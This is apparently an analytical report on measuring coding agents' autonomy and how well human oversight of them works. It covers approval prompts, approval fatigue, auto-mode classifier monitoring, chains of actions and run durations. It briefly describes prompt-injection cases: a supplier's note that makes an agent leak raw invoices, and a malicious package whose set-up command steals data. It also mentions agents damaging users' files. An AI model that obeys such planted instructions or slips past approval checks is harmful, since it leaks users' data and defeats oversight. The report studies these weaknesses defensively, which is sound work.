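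Users still have to choose bypass mode deliberately, but its share has also become harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks altogether. If engineers like these switch from bypass mode to auto mode, the bypass share falls and their agents' actions get an automated check, but a human approves hardly any more of those actions than before.

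The allow-rule figure has a similar problem, because auto mode suspends broad rules but leaves them in the settings file. A new survey of such files would still count those rules, even for a user who runs every session in auto mode.

The more useful number now is the share of users who leave the default, split by the mode they switch to. Users who switch back to Manual mode want to approve more actions personally, while those who switch to bypass mode don't want even the classifier to block actions. Anthropic's announcement didn't give the share of sessions that ran in auto mode before the change, so outsiders also have no baseline for judging how much difference the new default made.

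## Whether approving a prompt amounts to supervision

When a developer clicks "approve", she gives formal approval, which means the log records a human decision and the agent carries on. Her approval is effective only if she would have refused a bad action at the same point. In the discount repair, she approved two edits and three test runs, all harmless, so the log doesn't show whether she would have refused a command to delete the shop's orders if it had appeared in place of a test run.

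Counting unsupervised intervals means treating each approval as supervision. Whether that is justified depends on how often people refuse the actions they should refuse.

### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%, so the share of refusals more than halved. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Many customers also gained access to auto mode between the two dates, so the group that still saw prompts probably changed.

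Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If they are, careful users would also approve most of them. The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each see the same 1,000 prompts, 10 of which are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused (of 10) | Harmless prompts refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
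|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the dangerous ones | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches every danger and is fussy about the work | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Misses every danger and is fussy about the work | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The approval rates of a perfectly attentive reviewer and a completely inattentive one differ by one percentage point. The two fussy reviewers have the same approval rate, although one stops every dangerous command and the other stops none.

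If a share *d* of prompts is dangerous, and a reviewer refuses a fraction *c* of those and a fraction *f* of the rest, the approval rate is 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*. When *d* is small, *c* hardly affects the approval rate. But *c* is the number that matters for safety, and nobody can work it out from the approval rate without knowing which prompts were dangerous.

People also have reasons to refuse a harmless action. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65% chose, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. When users refuse a prompt, as they do 3% of the time, the reason may therefore often be a disagreement about the work.

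Users reject plans much more often than other prompts. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. This shows that Claude Code users are willing to say no when they have something they can judge. It is weaker evidence that they neglect the other prompts, because users may reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, and sending a plan back is a normal part of planning. A developer who rejects the plan for the discount repair may just want the refund code included.

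### An experiment with one dangerous prompt

Measuring *c* directly requires showing people a dangerous action and seeing whether they refuse it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful.

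Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused their commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). If the 10 dangerous prompts in the table resembled these, people would stop one or two of them and auto mode would stop about nine.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Both stopped another 137, and 110 got past both. Adding these testers as a second check on auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, a lower rate than they managed overall.

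Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as prompts accumulate, would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Someone who approves prompts without reading them reaches the fiftieth sooner than someone who reads each one. Part of the drop may therefore reflect which testers got that far, unless the vendor allowed for this when choosing when to swap in the dangerous command.

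Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode blocked during the experiment. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The March tests suggest that auto mode didn't get its 89% by blocking indiscriminately, since it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions then, but those tests used an earlier version.

### Would developers do better on their own code?

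Anthropic published the experiment a week before it made auto mode the default, and a low score for human review helped justify the change. That doesn't make the result wrong. Small design choices can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the choice of commands or testers could matter a lot. Anthropic describes the testers as "professional testers" in its text and as paid developers in the caption of its chart.

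The setting probably made people less careful. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and they were paid to complete a task. A developer who knows she is in a throwaway environment may reasonably approve things that she would never allow on her own laptop. Knowing that they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful, but they didn't know that the evaluation was about the prompts.

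An average of 13.6% could mean that every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the dangerous command, or that one tester in seven reads everything and would catch nearly any such command while the others read nothing. Each person was tested only once, so the data can't distinguish these cases. If the second is closer to the truth, some developers supervise their agents well by hand and would lose something by switching. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on), which makes sense only if some reviewers do far better than the testers did.

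The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people who work on high-stakes systems review agents' actions more carefully. The 65 developers who work on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents, or of worrying practices, 70% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

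Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of this size. Code review happens after the work, when the developer can see the changed lines, but a permission prompt appears during the work, when the developer has to predict an effect that may never show up in the code.

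These results show that high stakes are a poor predictor of who reads the prompts. The 86% figure is not an estimate of how many dangerous commands developers of medical systems would miss, because the data are self-reports from volunteers and, as Wu and colleagues point out, approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible.

### Independent experiments on approval

Two experiments from outside the companies that sell coding agents found higher detection rates, but under conditions that made bad actions easier to spot. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the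 action, approved 55% of the bad requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of those that went beyond the task.

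| Experiment | Who reviewed | Bad actions each person met | Bad actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People caught far more when bad actions were common. The experiments differ in too many other ways to credit this to frequency alone, but an effect of frequency would make sense, because anyone who has just seen three suspicious requests will look hard at the fourth. Real coding sessions are closer to the first row, with long runs of routine commands and very rarely a dangerous one. The 13.6% may underestimate how much developers catch on their own projects, but the two higher figures probably overestimate it.

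Refusal is also an imperfect measure of attention when the user might not mind the action. In Yan's study, 88% of the people who were asked to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of the approvals that count as failures were therefore probably deliberate.

### Too many prompts, or too little in them?

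Many developers say they are tired of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle them, and 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading and approving each request "exhausting".

In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that worked reliably, the testers in Anthropic's experiment should have caught many more of the dangerous commands, which were meant to stand out. People may not recognise a dangerous request if they have stopped reading by the time it comes.

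If fatigue is the problem, fewer prompts could mean better supervision. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, a system that asks about more actions lets more harmful ones through beyond a certain point. Anthropic's figures can illustrate how. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come anywhere. If the developer catches 17% of dangers in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the rest, her chance of catching this one is 11%. If a filter instead approves the 80 prompts that look safest and shows her the other 20, her chance is 17% when the dangerous prompt is among them. She therefore does better overall if the filter shows her at least about two thirds of dangerous actions, although she still misses most of them either way.

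Yan's results are a reason not to expect too much from reducing the number of prompts. One group of participants first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18. Yet they approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. The comparison isn't clean, because the participants' own rules determined which actions they saw, but having fewer prompts clearly didn't make them strict.

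A fully attentive person can also approve an action she should reject because the prompt leaves out what she needs to know. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, and the prompt doesn't show that the file contains what the user said must stay private.

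When Hossain and colleagues showed people the original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, the share of unsafe requests they approved fell from 55% to 32.5%. It fell to 24.2% when the prompt arranged the same facts to show the consequence of the action, although the study was too small to establish that the arrangement itself helped. People took about twice as long with either version as with the conventional prompt.

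Approval prompts in coding agents usually give the user little information. Wang and colleagues found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and traces 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases the user had switched approval off. In 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear, as with the command `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code the file contains. Because the reports cover only cases where files were damaged, they can't show how often review succeeds.

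Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, responded to Anthropic's experiment the day after it came out. He accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode beats asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He gave the example of a malicious package with instructions to fetch model files before running the tests, using a command that steals the user's data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it.

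A permission prompt would probably not stop it either, since the developer would see an ordinary-looking set-up command. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic makes a similar case for containment elsewhere, arguing that any probabilistic check will sometimes fail. Both treat human approval as too weak to be the main defence.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

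Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, about as severe as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

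Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions get flagged as well as on how often serious harm occurs. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 12 of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 12. If they flag 190 manual sessions in total, the share is 6.3%. If they flag 500 auto mode sessions in total, it is 2.4%. The two modes would be equally safe, and the gap would come entirely from the extra harmless sessions flagged in auto mode.

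Auto mode sessions could attract more flags because, for example, they run longer and contain more actions. Some of the extra flags might reflect protection, if sessions are flagged when the classifier blocks something dangerous the agent attempted. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many of every 10,000 sessions of each kind were harmful, whether or not they were flagged.

Manual sessions may also have involved riskier work. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Developers who followed that advice would have used manual approval for work where a mistake could destroy production data, and auto mode for the rest. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the people approving actions judged them better than the classifier did. Broad allow rules may also have let some harmful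 commands run in Manual sessions without a prompt.

The comparison therefore adds only a little to the experiment's evidence. It fits the view that manual approval stops few harmful actions, but the result could also arise because people kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

### Intervals that end with a reflexive click

If the developer approved all five prompts in the discount repair without reading them, no human judgement affected the work between her request and her review. Her longest effective unsupervised interval, the time between human inputs that could have stopped a bad action, was then the full twelve minutes instead of three.

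Counting only effective inputs reduces the estimated effect of auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If all the interruptions that disappeared were permission prompts, then eight of every nine human inputs used to be approvals, and the ninth was something else, such as a new message. At the testers' detection rate, only about 1.1 of the eight approvals would have been effective. Adding the ninth input gives roughly two effective inputs where there is now one. On these assumptions, the formal interval grew ninefold, but the effective interval only about doubled.

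The calculation uses a rate from an artificial setting, so "about doubled" is a rough estimate. The effective interval would have grown nearly as much as the formal one for developers who read every prompt, but hardly at all for those who had stopped reading them altogether. The latter group would also have gained an automated check.

The formal definition is still the only one a company can apply to its logs, because a click looks the same whether or not anyone read the prompt. Intervals measured this way are best treated as a minimum for how long an agent worked without human judgement, and they understate that time most for users who see the most prompts. The measure will therefore exaggerate how much more closely a user in Manual mode supervises an agent than a user in auto mode does.

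Even a reflexive click shows that somebody was there. If the developer goes to lunch after the first test run, an agent in Manual mode waits for her approval at its first edit, while one in auto mode may finish the repair and start on something else before she gets back.

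## How many actions agents take between human messages

Another way to gauge an agent's independence is to count the actions it takes between one human message and the next, ignoring approvals because clicking "approve" takes less thought than writing a message. In the discount repair, the agent took eight actions after the developer's only message.

### Several averages from one session

A chain is the series of actions (tool calls) that follows a single human message. If the four messages in a session lead to chains of 3, 5, 21 and 4 actions, the longest chain is 21 actions and the average is 8.25 (33 actions divided by four messages).

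For a single session, the average chain length equals total actions divided by total messages. With more sessions, the average of the session averages can differ from that ratio. Suppose a second session has one message and one action. The average of the two session averages (8.25 and 1) is about 4.6, but dividing all 34 actions by all five messages gives 6.8. The first method weights every session equally, while the second gives more weight to sessions with more messages.

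Researchers sometimes use a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few very long chains. For the four chains above, it is about 6. A report could therefore correctly give 21, 8.25 or about 6 for the same session, depending on the measure it uses.

The count also depends on how a study defines an action and a human message. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of agents that optimise performance-critical code, gives unusually explicit rules. It counts each tool call once, even if the call reappears when the software condenses the conversation, and it counts calls by subagents separately. It does not count tool results or automatic reminders as human messages, although Claude Code's logs also store these as "user" messages. Including them would greatly overstate human input and make the chains of actions between human messages look much shorter.

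METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, warns in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) that when one agent starts another, the instruction it writes may look just like a message typed by a person. METR checked 100 messages classified as human from its most advanced user and found none that were obviously misclassified.

Some studies count something other than tool calls. *TraceLab* (2026) counts steps (passes through the agent loop), each of which can contain several actions. *Codified Context* (2026) reports 16,522 "agent turns" for 2,801 human prompts in one software project, or about six per prompt. Those turns include consultations between agents as well as tool calls, so this ratio isn't directly comparable to counts of actions.

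### The longest chain doubled at Anthropic in 2025

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) analysed 200,000 transcripts of Anthropic employees' Claude Code use from February and August 2025. Between those months, the longest chain of consecutive tool calls in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

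According to Anthropic's summary, Claude Code used to complete "about 10 actions on its own before needing human input" and now completes around 20. This wording makes the longest chain sound typical. In the session with chains of 3, 5, 21 and 4, three of the four messages led to five actions or fewer.

The increase is still substantial. Fewer messages mean fewer chains, so the longest chain would normally have become shorter. Employees may have started to combine requests that they used to send in several messages. But dividing the same work evenly among 4.1 messages instead of 6.2 would have lengthened each chain by only about half, while the longest chain actually more than doubled. The August transcripts therefore probably also contained more work.

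The work in the transcripts also changed. The share involving new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share involving design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Anthropic's estimate of task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Implementing a new feature usually takes more actions than explaining an error message, so the chains of actions could have grown even if the agent handled each kind of task just as before. It isn't possible to separate the effect of this change from that of better models or greater trust using the data, and Anthropic cautions that its employees' habits probably don't generalise to other organisations.

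### Ten actions per prompt across Claude Code

Anthropic's later study covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic found that each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes to over 100. A typical session had about four turns. The average covers all seven months together, so it doesn't show whether the number of actions per prompt was growing.

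Anthropic found that about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, about 1 in 270 averaged more than 200, and about 1 in 2,300 averaged more than 500. Because these are session averages, more than 2% of sessions will have had at least one prompt that led to over 100 actions.

The reported average of 10 may be a geometric mean, which is what Anthropic plots when it breaks actions down by the user's expertise. The figures for long chains fit this reading. If the logarithms of the session averages follow a bell curve, with a geometric mean of 10 and 2% of sessions above 100, about 1 session in 265 would average more than 200, very close to the reported 1 in 270. The arithmetic mean would then be about 19, nearly twice the reported average, though this is a guess based on a few published points.

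The figure of 21 actions in August 2025 is an average of the longest chains, while the figure of 10 in the following months is an average over prompts, so the drop doesn't show that agents became less independent. A session with four prompts and an average of 10 actions per prompt has 40 actions in total, so its longest chain could be anywhere from 10 to 40 actions, and 21 would be unremarkable. The two studies also cover different people, since the first includes only Anthropic's employees. To show a decline, Anthropic would have to publish the same statistic for the same group at both dates.

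The similar numbers of human turns (4.1 in August and "about four" later) aren't evidence of stability either, for the same reason. They also don't belong in the same series as Anthropic's count of human interventions per session, which was 5.4 among employees that same August and so evidently measures something else.

### Expertise and who makes the decisions

Each prompt led to about five actions in typical sessions by novices and about 12 in sessions by experts. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not necessarily of programming. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

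Experts also give agents different work. Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up a five-level scale of expertise, after a regression controlled for the kind of work, the task's estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. The four steps from novice to expert would compound to about 41% more actions. The unadjusted gap is 140%, so much of it seems to come from what experts ask for and which models they use.

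The link between expertise and chain length is also partly circular, because a model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by how precisely the user framed directions and whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A precise instruction may both raise the rating and give the agent enough to work on for longer. In that case, the way people write prompts would still affect chain length, but a knowledgeable person who writes vague prompts would not necessarily get longer chains.

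Anthropic also used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session, sort them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attribute each to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

When users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. The lower figure makes sense because someone who chooses the files and commands has to keep sending messages. The higher figure may partly reflect reverse causation, since an agent that works longer runs into more choices the user never mentioned, like the refunds in the discount repair.

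The number of actions is a poor measure of how decisions are divided between the developer and the agent. A developer could write a two-page plan that leaves the agent only the commands to choose, and the agent might then take 60 actions. Another could write "make the checkout page better" and get six actions, with the agent deciding everything about what "better" means. The second agent would have more say over the result despite taking fewer actions.

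Long chains of actions can also be a sign of trouble. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study by Liu and colleagues of one week of GitHub Copilot use in June 2026. In the 9% of turns where a tool failed, the agent queried its model a median of 36 times, four times the normal median. Some of this difference arises because longer turns have more opportunities for something to fail. But an agent also adds to the count when it tries the same broken build a dozen times, so a long chain does not always mean steady progress.

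### SWE-chat and Copilot

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, because the transcripts are private. The best public alternative is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of real coding sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers had installed a logging tool called Entire. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions, 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls, or 5.6 calls per prompt. By September it had grown to about 18,000 sessions, 229,000 prompts and 2.0 million tool calls, or 8.7 per prompt.

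If the September release kept the earlier sessions and counted them the same way, the newly added ones average nearly 10 calls per prompt. Developers may have been giving agents longer tasks, but the sample also changed between the releases. The number of projects rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Developers on the new projects may have worked differently, or used agents that split their work into smaller calls.

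Baumann and colleagues also tracked the order of actions within a chain. Agents tend to begin by reading and searching, then move on to edits and builds. The last calls before the agent writes its answer are most often version-control commands, such as those that save or publish changes. Short chains may therefore consist mostly of reading and searching.

SWE-chat covers an unusual group of only 589 users, all of whom chose to publish their sessions. About 16% of sessions come from the project that develops the logging tool. The dataset lacks private company code and sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, because those logs never reach the public project. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not generalise.

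SWE-chat's prepared tables also can't show how chain length varies with permission settings. SALT-NLP's *Dataset Card for SWE-chat*, which documents the April release, lists columns for prompts, tool calls, results and timestamps, but none for permission modes or approvals. The values in the "strategy" column, such as "auto" and "manual", are settings of the logging tool, not permission modes.

The Copilot study is far larger, with 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users. Vaughan gives a mean of 43.6 tool calls and 6.1 turns per session, or about 7.1 calls per turn. The medians are much lower, at 13 calls and three turns. A few very long sessions can raise a mean well above the typical value, which may help explain why SWE-chat has about 11 prompts per session in its first release while Anthropic describes a typical session as having four.

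| Data | How the count works | Whose sessions | Date | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal study | Average of the longest chain in each transcript | Anthropic employees | February and August 2025 | 9.8, then 21.2 |
| Anthropic, wider study | Average per prompt | About 235,000 Claude Code users | October 2025 to April 2026 | About 10 |
| Baumann and colleagues, first release | All calls divided by all prompts | Developers who publish their logs | Released April 2026 | 5.6 |
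| Baumann and colleagues, current release | All calls divided by all prompts | Developers who publish their logs | September 2026 | 8.7 |
| Vaughan, on Copilot | Mean calls per session divided by mean turns per session | 3.2 million Copilot users | One week in June 2026 | About 7.1 |

Apart from those for the longest chains, the figures are all between about 5 and 10. The ranking within that range means little because the products, users and methods differ so much. But the agreement makes it unlikely that Anthropic's figure of 10 is badly wrong, and it suggests that most prompts lead to short pieces of work.

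The Copilot averages also combine very different users. For the largest group, the 41.7% of users who mostly had the agent read files, it made 4.8 tool calls per turn. It made 20 for the 9.2% who gave it complex, multi-step tasks and none for the 7.6% who only chatted. If every user counts equally, the overall average is about 6.2, and the 9.2% with complex tasks account for about 30% of it. Like the auto-approval rate, this average can change when the mix of users changes, even if each group uses the agent the same way as before.

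### When the same work gives a different count

The biggest problem with using actions per message to measure supervision is that approvals don't count as messages. In Manual mode, the discount repair took eight actions, one message and five approvals. The longest run of actions without human input was four, from the first test run until the agent had read the code. In bypass mode, the longest run would have been eight, but the number of actions per message is eight in both modes. A company could switch all its developers from Manual to bypass mode without changing its average.

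Counting approvals as human input would fix this, but it would again be unclear whether anybody read the prompts. The developer's eight actions would average 1.3 per input, so she would appear to be supervising very closely even if she approved all five prompts without reading them.

In SWE-chat, an agent's structured question to the user counts as a tool call and doesn't end the turn. If the agent takes ten actions, asks which database to use, gets an answer and takes ten more, the log can show one chain of 21 calls, even though a person made a decision in the middle. Such questions make up only 0.4% of all calls, so they can't distort the average much, but they could matter in the longest chains.

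Researchers must also decide whether to count messages that a user types while the agent is busy. The dataset card lists these messages separately and records whether each one reached the agent. Suppose the user in the four-message session had typed a correction after the tenth action of the 21-action chain. Counting it as a message would reduce the longest chain from 21 actions to 11 and the average from 8.25 to 6.6.

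Some sessions may start without a human message, which makes the number of actions per message meaningless for them. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of cloud agents that work on GitHub projects, averages 45.6 tool calls per session. In 18.0% of sessions, the work began when a developer assigned an issue, a written description of a bug or task that may have been intended for colleagues. Another 1.9% began because an automated workflow had failed.

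The amount of work in a single action also varies. Suppose a developer wants to rename a function that appears in 20 files. One agent edits the files one at a time, which takes 20 calls. Another writes a short script that changes all of them and runs it in a single command. The result is the same, but by action count the first agent appears 20 times as independent. A better model may be more likely to write the script, so progress could lower the count. In manual mode, the developer would have to approve 20 actions in the first case and only one in the second, and that single approval would cover all 20 changes.

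Shell commands make up about 46% of the tool calls in SWE-chat. A single command may list the files in a folder or run a program for an hour.

Including subagents' actions can change the count just as much. Suppose an agent starts four subagents to examine different parts of a project, and each takes 25 actions. A researcher would count four actions after the user's message if she included only the main agent's calls, but 104 if she added the subagents' calls, even though no single agent took more than 25 in a row. *Ask, Don't Equip* reports the two counts separately, so readers can at least see how much of the work ran in parallel.

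## How long agents run before they stop

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable.

The 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined slightly from mid-January. The same Anthropic post also gives a figure of about 42 minutes, which may be the level after the decline. These figures cover all interactive Claude Code sessions, and the 99.9th percentile is a seven-day average.

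### One turn in a thousand

At about four turns a session, one long turn in every 1,000 is one in every 250 sessions. A developer with five sessions every working day would therefore have one about every ten weeks on average, but long turns are almost certainly spread unevenly. Someone who hands over whole features may have several a week, and someone who mostly asks questions about code may never have one.

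The rise could therefore come from very few people. Suppose Claude Code handles a million turns in a week. If the 2,000 longest turns took twice as long and the rest didn't change, the 99.9th percentile would double and the median would stay the same.

These rare turns still matter, because a 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median ones. The user is probably still looking at the screen when a median turn ends after 45 seconds, but she may be in another room by the end of a 45-minute turn.

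It's unclear how much of a 45-minute turn is agent work, because Anthropic doesn't say in its post whether it subtracts time spent waiting for approval. If it doesn't, unanswered prompts could account for much of the top 0.1%. For example, if half of all turns contain a permission prompt, and one in 500 of those turns has a prompt that sits unanswered for 45 minutes, that is one turn in a thousand. Waiting can't easily explain why the figure rose, though, since people presumably left their desks about as often in September as in January.

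### Longer runs in other data

Jellyfish Research, part of a company that sells engineering analytics, found longer runs in the spring of 2026 using Claude Code telemetry, the usage records that the program sends out. The median was 1 minute, the 95th percentile 8 minutes, the 99th percentile 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile 94 minutes. The caption on Jellyfish's chart calls these session durations, but they are probably turn durations, because another Jellyfish chart shows similar values for the 99.9th-percentile turn.

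Jellyfish's 94 minutes is about twice Anthropic's January figure, but the two datasets differ too much to show that long turns doubled in length by spring. Jellyfish's data covers its customers' employees, while Anthropic's also includes students and hobbyists. Anthropic also leaves out runs started by a script, while Jellyfish hasn't separated them from interactive ones. One or two long scripted jobs per thousand turns would raise the 99.9th percentile a lot.

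Another difference is that Jellyfish counts time in whole minutes. It subtracts the first minute of a turn from the last and adds one, so no turn is recorded as shorter than one minute. The two medians are therefore compatible, and the rounding makes almost no difference to a 94-minute run. A Jellyfish turn ends when human activity appears in the telemetry. If clicking "approve" counts as human activity, a permission prompt would split a Jellyfish turn in two but not an Anthropic turn, which would make Jellyfish's durations shorter.

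Run length also includes idle time. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another woke every ten minutes to check something and produced no output, which Jellyfish compares to the behaviour of a bot. Idle waits were the main cause of long runs in work on user interfaces and data pipelines, while work on login and authorisation had the lowest share of idle time.

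Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive. The longest 0.1% of turns produced an average of 0.404 commits (saved sets of code changes), about 20 times the 0.020 average for turns below the 90th percentile in length. But the longest turns last far more than 20 minutes. If the shorter turns average two minutes, they produce more than twice as many commits per minute as the longest ones.

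The public dataset *TraceLab* covers 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. Their requests took 4.3 minutes on average, and about one in ten took longer than 6.4 minutes. This average is compatible with Anthropic's median of 45 seconds, because a few long requests can raise an average far above the median. For example, nine requests of 45 seconds and one of 36 minutes average 4.3 minutes.

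Baumann and colleagues found that the 99.9th-percentile turn in the September 2026 release of SWE-chat lasted almost an hour. The dataset has about 229,000 prompts, so only about 230 turns can be longer than that, and all of them come from developers who chose to publish their logs.

| Data | What the duration covers | Whose runs | Date | Typical run | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One turn, from start to stop | All interactive Claude Code users | September 2025 to early 2026 | Median about 45 seconds | 99.9th percentile: under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
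| Jellyfish Research | Whole minutes between human inputs, with idle gaps | Employees of Jellyfish's customers | Spring 2026 | Median 1 minute | 99th percentile: 27 minutes; 99.9th: 94 minutes |
| *TraceLab* | One request, from the user's message to the final response | 43 developers | September 2025 to June 2026 | Mean 4.3 minutes | 90th percentile: over 6.4 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | One turn | Developers who publish their logs | Released September 2026 | Not given | 99.9th percentile: almost an hour |

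The three figures for the 99.9th percentile range from about 45 to 94 minutes. By 2026, roughly one Claude Code turn in a thousand probably lasted about 45 minutes or longer, although some of that time was spent waiting.

### Waiting, and where a turn ends

In *TraceLab*, the 4% of tool calls that took longer than a minute made up 85% of the total time tools spent running. An agent that starts a 50-minute test suite and reads the result makes far fewer decisions than one that spends 50 minutes rewriting a program, but their turns can have the same duration.

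Some of those calls may seem slow only because the user took a while to respond. Codex logs record how long each tool ran. Claude Code logs don't, so the researchers measured the time from the agent's request to the tool's result. In Manual mode, that time would probably include any wait for the user to approve the action.

A longer duration can also just mean that the software is slow. *Introducing Zed's Agent Stats*, daily.dev's summary of data from the code editor Zed, reports that the 90th-percentile response time for Claude Sonnet rose from 294 to 425 seconds in three weeks. The summary presents this as rising latency, a problem for users, but a report on autonomy could use the same numbers as evidence that agents were working alone for longer.

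Automatic messages that look like human input can split one turn, or one chain of actions, into several. *TraceDance* (2026) reports that the average Claude Code session in its collection had 7.8 inputs labelled as user messages, of which the harness generated 2.0. In OpenClaw, another agent, the harness generated 7.4 of the 10.7 such inputs per session.

A 2026 change to Claude Code can have the opposite effect. Anthropic's study counted a turn as finished when Claude asked a question. According to a developer's blog post, *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, Claude Code now chooses an answer and continues if the user doesn't respond within 60 seconds. Users can extend the limit or turn it off. If Anthropic applied its old definition to the newer version, some turns that used to end with a question might now continue for another half hour, even though nobody had chosen to trust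 the agent more.

### Smooth growth or a jump with each model?

Anthropic and Jellyfish disagree about how new models affect the longest runs. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of run length rose steadily from September to January, without a sharp jump at each model release. It argues that each release should have produced a jump if capability alone determined run length. It suggests that runs also grew longer because experienced users came to trust the tool, gave it more ambitious work, and benefited from product improvements.

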